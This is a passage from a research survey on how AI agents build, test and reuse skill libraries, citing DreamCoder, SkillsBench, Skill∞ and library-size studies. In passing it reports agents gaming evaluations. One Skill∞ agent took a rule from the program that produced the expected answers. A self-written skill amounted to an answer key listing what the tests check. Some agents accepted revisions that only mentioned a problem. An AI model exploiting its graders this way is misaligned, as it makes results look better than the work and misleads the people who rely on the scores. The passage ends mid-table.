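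The most visible sign of compounding is nesting, where one saved skill calls another. If `find_place` made `get_postcode` easier to write, the code for `get_postcode` will normally call `find_place`. A library in which no skill calls another is probably not compounding, although soft reuse could have the same effect without a call. Nesting is shallow or absent in the earlier systems. LATM's tools can't call each other, and Agent Workflow Memory's postcode routine extends just one older routine.

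Nesting alone doesn't prove compounding, so the better evidence comes from comparing how well an agent learns with and without the earlier tools.

### How DreamCoder builds in layers

The classic example of a library that builds on itself is older than language-model agents. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns to write short programs from examples of what they should do. It might receive several lists of numbers, each with its sorted version, and have to find a program that sorts them.

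DreamCoder alternates between solving tasks and compressing its solutions. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve its practice tasks. In the sleep phase, it finds pieces that several solutions share and saves them to its library as new functions. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need. It then tries the tasks again with the larger library.

It saves a function only if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Suppose ten solutions all contain the same six calls, 60 in total. Storing the six calls once as a function and calling it ten times takes only 16. If just one solution contained them, saving the function would raise the total from six to seven.

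The pieces that solutions share aren't always obvious. In one case, DreamCoder had written one program to double every number in a list and another to subtract one from every number. It searched about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting each program and found that both apply an operation to each item in turn. It saved that pattern as a function, which programmers know as `map`.

New functions can call old ones, and this is how DreamCoder learned to sort. It first learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest number, and used that to find the *n*th largest. Here is the idea in Python, for lists without repeated numbers:

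```
def above(x, numbers):              # a simple filter
    return [y for y in numbers if y > x]

def maximum(numbers):               # nothing is above it
    for x in numbers:
        if len(above(x, numbers)) == 0:
            return x

def nth_largest(n, numbers):
    rest = [x for x in numbers if len(above(x, numbers)) >= n - 1]
    return maximum(rest)

def sort(numbers):                  # largest first
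    return [nth_largest(n, numbers) for n in range(1, len(numbers) + 1)]
```

To find the second largest number in the list 2, 9, 7, `nth_largest` keeps the numbers that are smaller than at least one other, which are 2 and 7. `maximum` then picks 7.

After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder found a sorting program in under ten minutes. The program needs only five function calls, but it takes 32 when written with only the functions DreamCoder started with. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

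The difference is so large because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If there are *b* functions to choose from at each step and the program has *d* steps, there are roughly *b*ᵈ programs to search. With ten functions and 32 steps, that makes 10³². Adding 20 saved functions raises *b* to 30, but if it also cuts the program to five steps, only 30⁵ programs remain, or about 24 million. (The ten starting functions are an invented figure, but DreamCoder did save around 20 new ones for working with lists.)

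This is compounding as defined here, since DreamCoder could not have learned to sort in a reasonable time without the functions it had already learned. It made similar progress on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, first building functions for adding and multiplying vectors, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of the 60.

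Across all the experiments, deeper libraries were associated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence that depth helps than the correlation suggests, because depth, success and the neural network's skill all tend to rise over the rounds. The network clearly matters too. On drawing pictures and building block towers, DreamCoder solved nearly all the test tasks, but no version without the library or without the network solved more than 60%.

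In a later version of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) explain that the method needs practice tasks that range from easy to hard, and that the same functions have to be useful throughout. Easy problems about lists, for example, would not prepare DreamCoder for hard problems about graphs.

A language model can write a sorting function in one go because it saw thousands of them in training, so DreamCoder's layers would be almost no help to it there. Layers should help a language model only with problems that are too long or too unfamiliar for it to solve directly.

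### What saved proofs add

*ProofEvolve* tests its system on both layered and ordinary problems. The system's language model can split a theorem into subgoals, repair a failed step, or apply a saved result, and Lean checks every step. The system saves each subgoal it proves, even if the whole theorem remains unproved.

Suppose ProofEvolve has saved the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. If the current goal is to show that 7 divides *x* or *y*, it can apply this result. Lean then requires proofs that 7 is prime, which is easy to check, and that 7 divides *xy*, which becomes a new subgoal if the system can't prove it immediately.

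The layered problems are the synthetic theorems from its reset test, where the success rate was 19.8% with a growing library and 7.3% without one. This experiment comes closer than any other with a language model to the test that compounding requires, because the later theorems were much harder to prove without the earlier results. But even with the library, about four out of five theorems remained unproved. The overall rates also don't show whether the library's advantage grew from one layer to the next, as one would expect if the gains were compounding.

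Reuse also helped ProofEvolve on 60 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 32 on average, but only 14 when it couldn't apply saved results. This doesn't show that results from one problem helped solve another, because the system saves subgoals as it works and may have proved and reused them within the same problem, much as LEGO-Prover seems to have done.

The researchers then tested the open model Qwen3.5-397B on a large collection of real competition-style theorems. The model attempted 9,584 of them once each, and its 5,546 successful proofs became the library. For each new theorem, the system added the eight most relevant proofs to the prompt, and the model got one attempt.

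Even after the researchers had removed duplicates from the collection, a panel of language models flagged 256 of the 1,000 test theorems as so similar to something in the library that they would have made the test too easy. On the remaining 744, the model proved 49.5% without the library and 53.4% with it. With eight random proofs from the library in the prompt, it proved 49.6%, so the gain came from choosing relevant proofs and not just from having examples.

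Most of that gain was already there with a much smaller library:

| Proofs in library | Gain over no library (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 |
| 4,000 | 4.2 |
| 5,546 | 3.9 |

The first 1,000 proofs added 3.3 points, or about 25 theorems. The other 4,546 added 0.6 points, or four or five theorems, which is within the variation between runs. One reason is probably that the prompt had room for only eight proofs, so a larger library could supply closer matches but not more examples. Showing the model 64 proofs raised the gain to 5.3 points, although showing it 32 gave only 3.4.

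These falling returns apply to a library whose proofs don't build on each other. The model wrote each saved proof without seeing the others, and on the test it used them only as examples to adapt, so the experiment measures soft reuse. A library of results that do build on each other might keep helping for longer.

The gain is also small compared with what a second attempt would add. Over three runs, the model proved 351 theorems with the library that it had failed to prove in the matching run without it. The net gain was only about 87, so it must have failed with the library and succeeded without it roughly 260 times. Retrying without the library after each failure with it would therefore have solved about another 12% of the theorems, three times the library's net gain. A second attempt takes much more computation than reading eight short proofs, but building the library took thousands of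 attempts.

Circuit designs are a more practical case of layered problems, because engineers often build large circuits out of repeated blocks. In *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent proved in Lean that circuits meet their specifications. One of the circuits adds two long numbers block by block, passing a carry from each block to the next. From its proof for this circuit, the agent saved a general theorem that correct blocks linked in this way give a correct total. To verify another adder of this kind, the agent only has to prove that a single block works.

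The researchers tested the library of theorems separately from a second library of written advice on constructing proofs. The table shows how many of the 63 circuits the agent verified within 40 rounds, where each round is one check by Lean.

| | Without saved theorems | With saved theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Without written advice | 58 | 63 |
| With written advice | 60 | 63 |

The saved theorems let the agent verify three to five more circuits. There was little room for a larger gain, since it could already verify 58 of the 63 without either library. The advice mainly saved time. The agent needed 18 rounds to verify all 63 circuits with both libraries, compared with 29 with only the theorems. Yang and colleagues counted verified circuits, so their results don't show whether saved theorems made it easier to prove further theorems worth saving.

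### When skills call skills

In Lean, it is safe to build results on earlier ones because a lemma that passes the check is true in every case it covers. Ordinary code has no such guarantee. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents build layers of it.

Their 126 tasks involve repetitive work, such as collecting the same facts about five different countries. An agent can save a sequence of tool calls as a program and run it again for the next country. In the standard setting, these programs can't call each other. The researchers then allowed nesting, up to ten levels deep:

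| Model | Setting | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No saved skills | 87% | 1.23 million |
| GPT-5.2 | Skills | 90% | 0.26 million |
| GPT-5.2 | Skills that call skills | 79% | 0.60 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No saved skills | 94% | 1.36 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Skills | 96% | 0.40 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Skills that call skills | 96% | 0.63 million |

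Simple skills cut GPT-5.2's token use by 79%, while its success rate rose by only three points. For the strongest models, the benefit is mostly lower token use. The weaker GLM-4.7's success rate rose more, from 72% to 86%. MiniMax-M2.1 used only 11% fewer tokens.

With nested skills, GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks than it did with no skills. Claude solved as many tasks as before but used over 50% more tokens than it did with simple skills.

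In a typical failure, an agent was compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds. Its lowest-level skill fetched the facts about each breed, but for some rare breeds the temperament was missing. The skill above it crashed when it tried to split the missing text into words, and this crashed the top-level skill that compiled the encyclopedia. SkillCraft rejects a skill for bad output only if more than half the output fields are empty or unknown, so a missing temperament alone would not cause a rejection.

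Small error rates add up quickly in a stack like this. If each layer works 95% of the time and the layers fail independently, a stack of five works

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77% of the time. That assumes each skill calls only one other. If every skill above the bottom layer calls two, the five layers contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 skill runs, and all of them succeed only about 20% of the time. To get the whole tree working 90% of the time, each skill would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

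Real failures aren't independent, because a bug in a shared skill can make every skill that relies on it fail on the same input. But fixing the bug also repairs all of them at once, which may be why the repair step helped Shi and colleagues' Minecraft agent so much.

The calculation also doesn't fully explain GPT-5.2's drop. With nesting, 95% to 99% of skill runs finished without an error, a higher share than with simple skills. But a program can finish normally and still return an empty or wrong answer, which then causes problems in the code that called it. Chen and colleagues also point to debugging, since tracing a fault through several layers can take more work than doing the task with basic tools. They conclude that small libraries of well-tested, unnested skills are currently the better choice.

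### Five rounds with a layered library

*SCAFFOLD*, a web agent, gets better results from nesting skills, perhaps because it tests them more thoroughly. It works through its practice tasks in rounds. After each round, the system groups successful runs that had similar instructions, and GPT-4o writes one function for each group. The function can call any skill already in the library, and the system saves it only if it works on a further example. When the agent uses a skill, a model checks the page before and after. If the result is wrong, the system retries the skill once before the agent takes over again.

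On a shopping site, the agent began with skills for clicking on text and filling in a field. In the second round it gained a skill for searching and filtering products, and in the third, one for buying the cheapest item in a category. By the fourth round it had a skill that restocks a pantry by calling the purchase skill in a loop. Over five rounds, the average depth of the library rose from 1.05 to 2.71 layers, counting a skill made only of basic actions as one layer.

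The researchers compared SCAFFOLD with older systems over the same number of rounds. Agent Workflow Memory and SkillWeaver, whose libraries have no layers, stopped improving after about two rounds. SCAFFOLD was still improving in the fifth round, when the researchers ended the comparison because of the cost.

But SCAFFOLD also trains the weights of its small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the successful runs after every round. A better model solves harder tasks, which then provide material for more advanced skills. SCAFFOLD attributes the compounding improvement to this training. SkillRL is a fairer comparison because it also trains its model, but its library has only two tiers. SkillRL improved only until about the third round, which suggests that deeper layers help, although the two systems differ in other ways as well.

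Removing one part at a time gives clearer evidence. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on WebArena and on websites the agent had not practised on.

| Version | WebArena | New websites |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42.7 | 43.5 |
| No merging of duplicate skills | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| No skills that call skills | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Library, but no weight training | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| Weight training, but no library | 30.4 | – |

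The library and the weight training both matter. On WebArena, adding the library to a system that already trained its weights raised the score by 12.3 points, and adding weight training to a system that already had the library raised it by 8.0. Nested skills didn't get extra actions, because every click inside a skill counted toward the limit of 30 steps per task.

The benefit of nesting looks much smaller for a frozen model. The researchers built the system up one part at a time from SkillWeaver, and before they added weight training, letting skills call each other raised the WebArena score by 2.1 points, from 31.9% to 34.0%. In the full system, nesting added 6.3 points. This may be partly because the trained model had learned when to use each skill. When the researchers trained it on the same runs with every skill call written out as ordinary clicks, it scored 38.6% instead of 42.7%.

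The rising curve isn't enough to show compounding, even for the full system. The score could keep rising while each round adds less than the one before, and five rounds are too few to tell where it would level off.

SCAFFOLD also depends on keeping its library tidy. Every two rounds, it merges skills that do the same thing, turns repeated steps into shared skills and removes unused skills. Like DreamCoder, it accepts a change only if it shortens the library and past solutions combined, and it also checks that success on a separate set of tasks doesn't fall. After five rounds, the library held 181 skills, compared with about 470 without tidying. Most of the 470 were near-copies, including several versions of the same login routine. In the tidied library, 64% of skills were useful for at least two tasks, compared with about 21% in the larger one. SCAFFOLD also scored 3.1 points lower on WebArena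 with the larger library, so the number of saved skills is a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

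## Can agents write skills as useful as those people write?

The quality of saved skills matters more than their number, and it can be judged by comparing them with skills that people wrote. An agent that writes a skill before trying the task usually gains nothing from it and sometimes does worse. If the agent can first practise on a similar task and check its work with tests, its skills can be about as useful on average as those people write, though they help with different tasks.

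### What a skill folder contains

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can load skills from folders. Each folder has a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description and then gives instructions. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run and documents for it to consult. Here is an invented example:

```
flood-frequency/
    SKILL.md
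    scripts/fit_floods.py

SKILL.md:
    name: flood-frequency
    description: Estimate how rare a flood is from river flow records.

    1. Find the highest flow in each year.
    2. Run scripts/fit_floods.py, which fits a Log-Pearson
       Type III distribution to those values.
    3. Check that the record covers at least ten years.
```

An agent sees only a skill's name and description until it opens the skill, so it may never open a good skill that has a poor description.

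The format has spread quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in a 2026 snapshot, though some may appear in more than one collection. Of the roughly 767,000 folders they could download, 60% contained only one file.

### What curated skills add

SkillsBench has 87 tasks based on professional work, such as finding flood-prone sites in river data or scheduling machines in a factory. Each task comes with curated skills and a set of tests. The tests are ordinary programs, so no model judges the answer, and the agent's work must pass all of them. A skill may explain a method but may not contain the answer or any filenames or values from the task. The task instructions don't say which skill to use.

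In the mid-2026 version, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, running each task three times with the curated skills and three times without them. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

With the skill, the pass rate on the flood task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Without it, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. The skill specified the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and gave the exact function calls. The models' training data probably included this method, but the agents rarely used it without the skill.

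The average pass rate fell by up to 7.4 points on 13 of the 87 tasks. In one of them, an exam-scheduling task, agents followed the skill's general recipe instead of a more direct approach that worked better.

The average gain of 16.6 points is close to a best case, because the reviewers rejected tasks that agents could do without guidance and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general.

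### What happened when agents wrote the skills

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could replace the curated skills with their own. In one session, an agent read the task and looked through its files, then wrote one or more skills for that type of task. It had Anthropic's own skill for writing skills to help it, but its instructions were not to solve the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills available. The researchers ran this test with three of the 18 combinations:

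| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-generated skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A few runs with these skills are missing, but if the table counts them as failures, they account for at most about one point of the drop with Claude and Codex and three with Gemini.

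To find out why, the researchers read the records of runs with unusually large differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 such runs with Codex and Gemini, the second agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills. The scaffolds automatically draw an agent's attention to curated skills, but apparently did not do so reliably for generated ones.

With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task, because both sessions shared a single run. In one case, the first agent had to write a skill for converting a 3D scene to another file format. It produced a correct conversion and checked it, but saved it only in a temporary folder because it wasn't supposed to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill, so the task failed.

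Other skills contained confident mistakes. One told the agent that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units. Two agents ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The example is less damning than it sounds, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.)

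In the clearest case where a self-generated skill beat a curated one, the skill was close to an answer key. The task was to stop parts of a web page from jumping around as it loads. The agent that wrote the skill had looked through the page's code, and it named the faulty components and listed every element that the tests check. The skill would be little use on any other page.

These causes don't fully explain the results. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, so unopened skills could explain why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell. With Codex and Gemini, the skills were also ready before the scored runs began, so writing them can't have used up the agent's time. Confident mistakes probably explain part of the 11-point drops, but the researchers read too few runs to say how much.

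The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported a much smaller loss, averaging 1.3 points over five combinations of older models and scaffolds. In that version, a single agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task in the same session, so it could still see its own reasoning. The later version used separate sessions, which is closer to how a skill library works, since an agent normally reads skills written in past sessions. Because the two versions used different models and procedures, the larger loss in the later one doesn't show that agents got worse at writing skills.

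### Writing a skill before trying the task

Neither version tests how a library normally builds up. The agents in earlier sections mostly attempt a task first and save what worked. In SkillsBench, the agent writes the skill without attempting the task or seeing any test results. Apart from what it finds in the files, it can only write down what the model already knows, which the same model could have used while solving the task.

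*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) reports a similar result for investment management. Its tasks include choosing a portfolio, estimating losses in a market crash and extracting figures from company filings. Across eight models, curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents wrote their own skills at the start of each task, the average was 0.371. The 0.005 gain over having no skills could easily be chance, and the median number of tokens per task rose from about 20,000 to 40,000.

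The agents opened their own skills in 97.7% of these runs, so unopened skills can't explain this result, though they may explain part of the SkillsBench result.

FinSkillBench partly compares tested programs with untested notes, because its curated skills included programs for the calculations as well as better advice. Choosing a portfolio of 30 shares, for example, requires a table of 900 numbers that describe how the share prices move together. When a model copies out such a table, it makes small errors that can change which portfolio looks best. The curated scripts read the exact numbers instead, and the score on the simplest version of this task rose from 0.247 to 0.719. Curated skills made no difference on a task that mainly involved looking up figures in filings.

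Bek and colleagues acknowledge that their test was strict, because the agent had to write its skills, reread them and solve the task within 12 turns. They suggest that self-generated skills might still help if the agent can keep them over many tasks, test them and correct them. Their benchmark doesn't measure this.

### Skills that agents test and revise

In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the agent practise before it writes a skill. For each of 83 SkillsBench tasks, the system first makes four attempts at a practice version, each following a different plan. The agent compares the attempts that passed with those that failed and writes a skill based on the differences. A separate agent then checks the skill for problems such as filenames copied from the practice data. In a second round, four fresh agents attempt the practice task with the skill, and the first agent fixes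 whatever went wrong.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on the original tasks was 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with curated ones. With SkillEvolver's skills, it was 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two.

The second round also showed when agents weren't opening a skill. On a household chore-planning task, the first version of the skill's instructions were correct, but its description didn't prompt the agents to read them, and every run failed. Rewriting only the description raised the pass rate to 100%.

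Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe a more flexible system from October 2026. The agent runs the current skill on practice tasks, works out why it failed and writes one or two revisions. It tests each revision and has a separate reviewer check it, then decides which version to build on and whether to continue, with a limit of four revisions per skill. The researchers compared several methods on the 83 tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna running in Codex:

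| Source of the skill | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Agent, before trying the task | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-writing procedure, run without people | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Skill∞'s lead over curated skills is small but fairly consistent, at 4.3 points here, 5.3 with another model and 3.6 with another scaffold. SkillEvolver beat curated skills by 13 points in its developers' tests but trailed them by about two points here, so its earlier lead may have depended on the model.

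Skill∞ also revises its own instructions for improving skills. When the researchers kept the original human-written instructions, the pass rate was 55.9%, almost the same as with curated skills. Testing and revising skills therefore roughly matched human skill-writing, and the improved instructions accounted for Skill∞'s lead over curated skills.

### How close was the practice to the test?

Tao and colleagues had Skill∞ practise on the tasks released with SkillEvolver, each a variant of one of the 83 tasks in the final test. The variants have different data and filenames, and sometimes a slightly different subject, but the form of the answer and the format of the tests stay the same. An agent can't pass by memorising answers from practice, but it can learn what kind of file the tests require and which mistakes they catch.

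The agent also received a lot of feedback. It could see the records and scores of its practice runs and read the practice tests and reference solutions. In one task, it had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. Its skill failed at first because it assigned some shapes to the wrong group and put them in the wrong position. The agent wrote in its notes that it found the correct rule in the program that generated the expected answers. After it added that rule and a script to the skill, the pass rate on the real task rose from 0% to 100%.

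The learning was useful, but some of the knowledge came from the supplied solution rather than from trial and error. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody appears to have revised the curated skills after watching GPT-6 Luna fail at near-copies of the tasks. Each Skill∞ skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens to develop, although most of this was repeated text that costs less to process.

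The self-taught skills also helped with different tasks than the curated ones did. On tasks that the agent never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with curated skills, it succeeded in 58.5% of runs with curated skills, 29.2% with Skill∞'s skills, and only 1.5% with skills written before trying the task. On the 19 tasks that the agent never solved alone or with curated skills, it succeeded in 30.5% of runs with Skill∞'s skills. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers sorted the tasks by how well curated skills had done. Still, the agent evidently learned some things through practice that the people who wrote the curated skills had left out, though it didn't learn everything they knew.

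The results by subject show the same pattern. Skill∞ did better than curated skills in software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%) and worse in natural science (57.1% against 67.1%). In finance it scored 26.7%, slightly below the agent with no skill. Each of these subjects has only 9 to 14 tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain.

These results are evidence of accumulation, but Skill∞ and SkillEvolver make a separate skill for each task. The agent in the test doesn't have to find the right skill among many.

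### Learning what to save over many tasks

Two other systems keep a skill library as they move through a series of tasks. In *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model does the tasks, and a second model, the curator, adds, revises and deletes skills after each one.

The researchers trained the curator's weights on groups of related tasks. Each group starts with an empty library, and the curator gets most of its reward when the frozen model succeeds at later tasks in the group, so it gets little for a skill that reads well but doesn't help. It also gets smaller rewards for valid edits, well-written skills and keeping the library short.

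The SkillOS paper reports results on ALFWorld, a text game about household jobs such as heating food and putting it in the right place. Both models were versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows the share of 140 test tasks that the frozen model completed.

| Who manages the library | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no library) | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training | 50.7% |
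| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 53.1% |
| Best earlier memory system | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a curator | 61.2% |

Training the curator added 8.1 points, and the small trained model did better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recognizing which lessons will be useful later apparently takes more than general ability, and a model can learn to do it from what happens when another agent uses the lessons. The lead over the best earlier system is less certain, because it is only slightly larger than the variation between SkillOS runs.

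The other system, *Memento-Skills* (2026), revises its skills without training the model that does the tasks. After a wrong answer, a model looks through the record, picks the skill most likely to have caused the error and rewrites its instructions or code. If that skill keeps failing, the system redesigns it or writes a new one. Before keeping a change, the system runs the revised skill on a test case it makes up, and restores the old version if the test fails.

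The agent that updates its skills was more accurate than a version that doesn't, by 13.7 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. The published percentages imply a rise from about 18% to 39% on the exam. The skills transferred best to new questions when the library covered the same subject areas as the benchmark.

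### The agent learns what it can check

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these results. Agents that wrote skills without trying the task did about as well as agents with no skills, or worse. *Memento-Skills* made large gains, but its judge compares each answer with the correct one while the system is learning. SkillOS trains its curator on the outcomes of tasks. Voyager did much worse without its verifier.

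One comparison in the SkillEvolver experiments nearly isolates this effect. Zhang and colleagues adapted Anthropic's skill-writing procedure to run without people and gave it the same practice material as SkillEvolver. The adapted procedure could try out its skills, but the results were graded by other models rather than by the task's own tests. It reached 33.9%, compared with 29.9% without skills and 48.2% for SkillEvolver after one round. It also cost more, about $7 per task against $3.64, so higher spending doesn't explain SkillEvolver's better result. The two systems differ in other ways too, such as SkillEvolver's use of four different plans, so the source of the grades may not explain the whole gap.

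*FreeEvolve* (2026) reports a related test of a skill for improving other skills. In every environment, a version that a model revised after seeing how its changes worked in practice beat a version that a model rewrote without seeing any results.

An agent can also misread a test result. Skill∞'s original instructions let the agent accept a revision that tied with the previous version, as long as it addressed a known problem, so the agent kept changes that mentioned the problem without fixing it. The improved instructions require evidence from the practice run that the change made progress on that problem. The share of tied revisions it accepted then fell from 83% to 54%.

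An agent can learn the wrong rule even from a reliable test if the test covers too few cases. SkillEvolver practised filling in a medical form and learned to leave a box blank if the description didn't mention it. The real task was a court form, where some boxes need an explicit "no". The agent had passed all four runs without a skill, but it failed all five with the new one. A second round of practice strengthened the mistaken rule, because leaving unmentioned boxes blank was correct on every practice form.

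For this reason, agents can probably teach themselves most easily where a program can check the result, as in much of coding and mathematics. Many other tasks can't be checked this way. A report can pass every test of its format and still give bad advice, and a model asked to judge it may make the same mistakes as the writer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where a program can score the work reliably.

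SkillOS partly avoids this problem. Once trained, its curator relies on the system's own judgement of whether each task succeeded. But the curator was trained on real outcomes from the same household game, and it might do worse on tasks where nobody could provide real outcomes for training.

Even the skills that agents taught themselves relied on human work. People wrote the original SkillsBench tasks, including their tests and reference solutions, and the practice versions were variants of those tasks. To get the same results in a new field, an organisation would need fewer people to write skills, but it would still need tests written by someone who knows what a correct answer looks like.

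## Does a growing library keep helping?

A larger library covers more tasks, but it also makes the right skill easier to miss. In tests with up to 202 skills, agents lost much of the benefit as the library grew, mainly because they stopped opening the skill they needed. Better search and regular tidying recover part of this, so most of the loss probably comes from how today's agents find and choose skills.

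In an invented example of the two effects, an agent with 50 skills has a relevant one for 30% of its tasks and picks it 90% of the time, so the library helps with 27% of tasks. With 200 skills, the agent has a relevant one for 60% of tasks but picks it only 40% of the time, so the library helps with 24% of tasks, slightly fewer than the smaller one did.

Increasing coverage has diminishing returns. In ProofEvolve, the first thousand saved proofs brought most of the gain. Most of the experiments below start with the right skill already in the library and add others around it, so they measure the drawbacks of a larger library but not the benefit of covering new tasks.

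### Picking one skill from a list

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a task and a list of skills with one-line descriptions. The models only had to reply with the number of the best skill. Both chose correctly more than 95% of the time with libraries of up to 20 skills, apart from a slight dip in the smallest ones. Accuracy fell quickly beyond 50 skills and was about 20% at 200.

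The paper fits these results with the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ),

where *N* is the number of skills and α is the accuracy with a very small library. When *N* equals κ, accuracy has fallen to half of α. The exponent γ sets how steep the fall is. For the two models, κ came out between about 84 and 92 and γ between about 1.6 and 1.7.

With α = 1, κ = 90 and γ = 1.7, accuracy with a library of N skills is 1/(1 + (N/90)^1.7). That gives 93% at 20 skills, 73% at 50, 46% at 100 and about 20% at 200. This decline seems too gradual to call a "phase transition", as the paper does.

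In the July 2026 survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Yubo Li attributes much milder figures to the same study:

| Skills | Fitted curve | Survey's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 92% |
| 128 | 35% | 78% |
| 256 | 14% (beyond the tested range) | 64% |

The survey's figures don't match any experiment in the second version of the paper. The paper's main test used libraries of 5 to 200 skills, but none of 64, 128 or 256, and its other tests used at most 150. The survey's milder figures might come from an earlier version or be a mistake. Either way, the paper's experiments support the steeper curve.

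That curve may reflect near-duplicate skills more than library size. The largest library held all 200 skills, five in each of 40 categories. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20%, which is about what both models scored.

A second experiment supports this explanation. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and a look-alike for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With two look-alikes for each of the ten, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

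Some of these errors would be harmless in practice. The paper describes the look-alikes as skills that would give a wrong answer, but its appendix examples include "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", which all do the same job, so an agent could pick any of them and still get the right total.

### Newer models often open nothing

In a real task, an agent can also ignore its skills, which the test above didn't allow. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on work with real files. The agent saw only each skill's name and short description until it opened the skill, as with the skill folders described earlier.

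To test the effect of library size, the researchers installed the right skill alone or with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. The models mostly opened the right skill when it was the only one. With 10 skills installed, they opened it less often, especially the weaker models, but going from 10 to 30 made little further difference. With 10 or more skills, the models opened a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs. In nearly all the other runs where they failed to open the right skill, they opened none.

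A library of 30 is still small. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, went up to 202 skills with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench. They first gave the agent only skills that they had found to help with the task, then added others:

| Library | Opened only helpful skills | Opened an unhelpful skill | Opened no skill | Fall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
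| Helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 52 skills | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 8 points |
| 102 skills | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 14 points |
| 202 skills | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% | 21 points |

Here the decline continued well past 30 skills. As in *SKILL-USE*, the agents' mistake was mostly to open no skill at all, which accounts for about three quarters of the shift away from helpful skills. But a misleading name can also be very harmful. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent opened a skill called "video-frame-extraction" instead of the helpful skill in all 26 runs.

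A long list of skills could also hurt performance by filling the prompt with irrelevant text. Song and Wei estimate that at 202 skills, changes in which skills the agents opened accounted for 14 of the 21 points lost. The longer prompt would account for the other seven, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The 21-point drop is probably larger than it would be across ordinary tasks, because Song and Wei kept only tasks where a skill had raised the pass rate by at least four points. Missing the skill could therefore lower the agent's pass rate on every task they kept.

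How often an agent opens the right skill also depends on the scaffold. In the main *SKILL-USE* test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 opened it in about 97% of runs in either. When the researchers put the full text of the skill into the prompt, the models that had often failed to open it improved most.

To benefit from a skill, an agent also has to follow it after opening it. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the right skill with runs by the same model without a library. Agents that followed the skill closely completed more of the task than the same model did without a library. Those that scored below about 0.5 out of 1 for following the skill completed less, often because they started a prescribed method but didn't finish it.

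### Searching 34,000 public skills

Public collections are too large to list in a prompt, so the agent has to search them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and made 84 SkillsBench tasks harder in stages. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of their three models passed.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
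|---|---|---|
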